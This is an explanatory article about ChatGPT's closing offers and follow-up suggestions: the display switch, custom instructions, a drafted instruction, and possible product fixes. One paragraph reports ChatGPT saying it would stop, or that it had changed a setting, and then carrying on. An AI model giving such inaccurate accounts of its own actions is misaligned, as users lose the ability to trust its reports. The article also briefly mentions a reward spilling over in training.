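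Some business software makers clearly explain how to turn suggestions off. Gumloop's *How Do I Turn Off Suggested Follow-Up Questions in Agent Chat?* (2026) says that its agents show up to three clickable suggestions after each reply, and that a switch called "Follow-Up Prompts" turns them off for one agent at a time. CoreMedia's *Turning off Suggestions* describes a switch that stops the software from generating suggestions, which saves time and computing that hiding finished suggestions would not.

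### What happened to ChatGPT's switch

OpenAI announced clickable "suggested replies" for ChatGPT in August 2023. VentureBeat reported that Logan Kilpatrick, who ran OpenAI's developer relations, called them "very useful to reduce fatigue".

ChatGPT had a switch for follow-up suggestions by May 2025, but OpenAI had not mentioned it in its release notes as of 30 October 2026. Users' reports give a rough history of where the switch appeared.

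| Date | Where users found the switch | Where they couldn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Website and iPhone app | Android app |
| March 2026 or later | Mobile app | Website |

The first row comes from a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions*, where PatternThrone, an Android user, reported on 8 May 2025 that the option was missing. The second comes from TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*. OpenAI may have removed the switch from the website between the two reports, or it may show different settings to different accounts.

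It is unclear whether the setting for switching follow-ups off still exists. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* covers settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. It doesn't mention follow-ups, but it isn't presented as a complete list of settings.

The switch's label, "Show follow up suggestions in chats", is the best clue to its purpose. The word "show" suggests that it controls something the app displays. OpenAI was much clearer about a similar feature in October 2026, when it began predicting the user's next message in Codex. In the release notes, it explained where the prediction appears, how to accept it and how to remove it with the "Show predictions" switch.

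### Reports from people who turned it off

In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, an editor describes turning the switch off and returning to a conversation, where ChatGPT kept making offers. Several people in the forum thread had the same experience, and one called the switch a "placebo button". Another post, *Disabling Follow-Up Questions never worked for as long as I had ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT still sometimes offered to write the next chapter of a story after follow-ups had been disabled for a year.

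These reports are anecdotal. Nobody counted the follow-up offers before and after, and people whose problem has gone away have little reason to keep posting. The thread's first reply told the original poster to use the switch, and the answer was "That's a relief."

It's also hard to tell what some of the posters meant. When one asked whether the thread was about buttons or questions in the text, another said it was about the questions, and that the switch had removed them in a web browser but not in the mobile app. A display switch shouldn't be able to remove questions from the text, so either this one did more than its label suggests or the poster was describing buttons. The reports that the switch failed are easier to believe, since that is what one would expect if it controls only buttons.

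### Custom instructions reach the model

Custom instructions are more likely to remove closing offers, because they are part of the model's input. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, they are available on every plan, on web, desktop and phones. Users on the Free and Go plans can save up to 1,500 characters, and users on most other plans up to 5,000.

The TechRadar editor tried two custom instructions. The offers continued after "Do not ask follow-up questions" but stopped after "You should never end a response by asking a question". The second instruction is easier to check, which may have helped. The first may also never have reached the model, because changes to custom instructions affected only new conversations until 7 November 2025. The article appears to date from August 2025, and the editor mentions starting a new chat only for the second attempt.

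The same editor tried again in the later article, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. ChatGPT had explained heart valve replacement well and then offered four more topics, including famous people who'd had the operation. The editor spent half an hour reading about them. This time the editor told ChatGPT not to suggest related topics, deeper dives, examples or extras, and to "End responses cleanly after delivering the core answer". The offers became less frequent but didn't disappear, as is usual with instructions in the prompt.

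One person in the forum thread wrote that custom instructions seemed to work with GPT-4o, but that GPT-5 appeared to ignore them completely. That complaint may be out of date, because OpenAI said in November 2025, without giving figures, that GPT-5.1 followed custom instructions more reliably.

Before concluding that ChatGPT has ignored an instruction, a user should check that it applies to the conversation:

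- The "Enable customization" switch has to be on.
- Temporary chats leave out custom instructions unless the user asks for personalized responses when starting the chat.
- A "Sources" icon under some replies lists what helped personalize them, including custom instructions, although OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

A user can also make the request in the chat, for example "Stop offering me more work." This is the quickest method, but it covers only one conversation, and the chatbot can stop following it. SlashGear's *You Can Stop ChatGPT (And Other AI Chatbots) From Glazing* describes using an in-chat instruction against flattery and sometimes having to enter it again when ChatGPT went back to flattering. One forum user pasted the same request into every new conversation, until another user, romanr, asked in August 2025 why they didn't save it as a custom instruction.

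ChatGPT's assurances that it will stop adding follow-ups are unreliable, because a model can write that it has changed a setting without changing anything. One person in the thread complained that it said it would stop and then continued. Another had spent a month letting ChatGPT "correct the code" that was supposed to disable follow-ups.

### An instruction that keeps the useful questions

The editor's successful instruction, "You should never end a response by asking a question", is both too strict and too lenient. It forbids a reply consisting only of "Which Sam do you mean?" but allows "Let me know if you want a version focused on themes like fate", a kind of ending the editor had also complained about.

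The following instruction tries to avoid both problems:

> Stop when you have answered. Don't add a question, an offer of more work or a hint of what else you could tell me, however you word it. Before you answer, ask me for a missing fact only if you can't do the task well without it or a wrong guess would be hard to undo. Otherwise guess, and state the guess in one sentence. If I've missed something that could cost me money or hurt someone, tell me instead of asking if I want to know. If I ask for a quiz, an interview or a chat, ask questions as normal.

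| Part of the instruction | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Stop when you have answered | Says what to do, without naming a phrase that the model might then repeat |
| No question, offer or hint, however worded | Covers satisfaction checks, offers and teasers, so that "If you want, I can" doesn't replace "Would you like me to" |
| Ask for a missing fact only if… | Keeps the question about which Sam should get the message |
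| Otherwise guess, and state the guess | Keeps the sentence about which Rochester the answer covers |
| Tell me directly | Turns "Do you want to check your tax code?" into "Your tax code may be wrong" |
| Quiz, interview or chat | Lets a language learner practise without editing the settings |

The instruction is about 500 characters long, a third of the space on a free plan. It still relies on the model's judgement, since a program can't check a condition like "can't do the task well". A shorter version could keep only the first sentence and the one about missing facts, but it would let through a few more teasers.

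The instruction "Never ask me any questions" can block useful clarifying questions along with unwanted offers. If someone gets 30 replies a day, and half of them end with an offer that takes three seconds to read, removing every offer would save 45 seconds a day. If the instruction also stopped the assistant from asking a clarifying question, and the user then spent an hour apologizing for the resulting mistake, that hour would cancel 80 days of savings. The risk is much lower for a person who only asks for recipes and trivia than for one whose assistant can send messages or spend money.

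### When an offer becomes a failure to follow instructions

A guideline in the October 2025 Model Spec encourages closing offers in chat, so ChatGPT's offers are consistent with it by default, though they may be annoying. An explicit request from the user overrides a guideline. If the user has written "Don't offer me more work" and the model still offers more, it has failed to follow an instruction, however helpful the offer is.

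The exceptions are a contrary instruction from a developer, which outranks the user's, and a later request from the same user.

Turning off the display switch doesn't instruct the model unless the app passes the choice on, and OpenAI has not said publicly that it does. A model that still makes an offer hasn't necessarily disobeyed an instruction. The user has good reason to be annoyed, but the fault lies with the label, which overstates what the switch does.

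### Personalities and tone settings

ChatGPT's preset personalities affect closing offers only indirectly. OpenAI describes the "Efficient" personality as giving direct answers "without extra words", so it is the obvious choice for someone who dislikes offers. With "Friendly", ChatGPT may occasionally ask a clarifying question.

OpenAI illustrates seven styles with sample replies to the same nine requests. The Default reply about a text adventure game ends with an offer to add more locations and characters. The Professional reply about a message that someone has read but not answered includes an offer to look at the message. None of the Efficient samples includes an offer. Many samples are only opening lines, so they don't reliably show how often each style ends with an offer.

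The separate tone settings are an even less direct way to control follow-ups. With enthusiasm set to "More", ChatGPT is supposed to show more "curiosity, and active interest", which could easily lead to more questions. Setting it to "Less" makes replies calmer, but OpenAI says they should stay just as long and complete, so ChatGPT could still calmly offer to make a table.

### Copilot, Claude, Gemini and Grok

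On 6 February 2026, DeirdreW asked Microsoft for a switch to hide the suggestion bubbles under replies from Copilot, its AI assistant (*Add User-Controlled Toggle Button to UI to Disable Automatic Copilot Suggestion Bubbles*, 2026). DeirdreW uses Copilot to capture ideas and had set its global preferences to make it act as a transcriptionist. The bubbles kept appearing, and there was no way to turn them off.

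Unlike the TechRadar editor, who had a switch for the buttons but wanted to change the text, DeirdreW had an instruction for the text and wanted to remove the buttons. Kilpatrick thought suggested replies reduced fatigue, but DeirdreW found that they were distracting and interrupted creative work. Microsoft may have added a switch for them since February.

The other assistants also take standing instructions. Claude has user preferences, and Google's Gemini app lets users save instructions. xAI's Grok offers three preset personalities and a custom one for which users write their own prompt, according to SlashGear. A user can therefore paste much the same text into all of them, although the results may differ. Gemini makes few closing offers through the API, which hints that those in the app come from an instruction Google put there. If so, the user's request has to override that instruction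 more than a trained habit.

### What a setting for the text would have to do

OpenAI could add a "Follow-up questions" setting next to "Warmth", with the same choices of More, Default and Less. Three levels would be better than an on/off switch, because some people want more questions.

The simplest way to build a setting for follow-up questions is to add an instruction to the prompt whenever someone chooses "Less". OpenAI could test the wording on thousands of conversations, which a user can't do. The instruction would still fail sometimes. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the characteristics it offers now.

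A more thorough approach is to train the model to obey the setting. Some training conversations would carry a marker for "Less", and the grader would deduct points for needless offers only in those. But the penalty might affect other conversations too, as in OpenAI's goblin problem, where a reward meant for one personality changed replies that didn't use that personality. ChatGPT might then stop asking questions even of users who had chosen "More". Training two separate models would avoid this, but OpenAI would have to test and run both.

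The app could also have a second model read the end of each finished reply and cut any needless offer. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, 400 end with a needless offer and 50 with a question the assistant needs to ask. If the second model catches 95% of the offers and wrongly cuts 2% of the needed questions, it leaves 20 offers and removes one needed question. A filter that deletes every final question would remove all 50 needed questions and still miss offers phrased as statements, such as "If you want, I can...".

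Editing works best with an instruction. In the earlier illustration, 8% of replies still contained an offer after the user gave an instruction, so the user had an 81% chance of seeing at least one offer in 20 replies. If a checker then removed nine in ten of the remaining offers, only 0.8% of replies would contain one, and the chance of seeing any in 20 replies would fall to about 15%.

ChatGPT displays a reply while the model is still writing it, so the app would have to hold back the last sentence or two until the checker had finished. This is harder with GPT-6, which since October 2026 has been able to start answering and add findings later, so the app may not know which sentence is last.

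The app would also have to delete the offer from the model's record of the conversation. Otherwise the user might type "Yes, great" about the party plan, and the model would treat that as a request for the checklist it had offered. Deleting the offer would also prevent the model from copying the pattern from its earlier replies.

In a fourth design, the model would write any offer in a field separate from the reply, and the app would show it as a button. People who like offers could click it, and everyone else could hide it with the kind of switch the TechRadar editor thought ChatGPT already had. The model might still put an offer in the reply, so this design would also need some training or checking. GPT-6 can also put interactive elements inside a reply, and a switch that hides only the app's own buttons wouldn't hide a "Make a checklist" button placed there.
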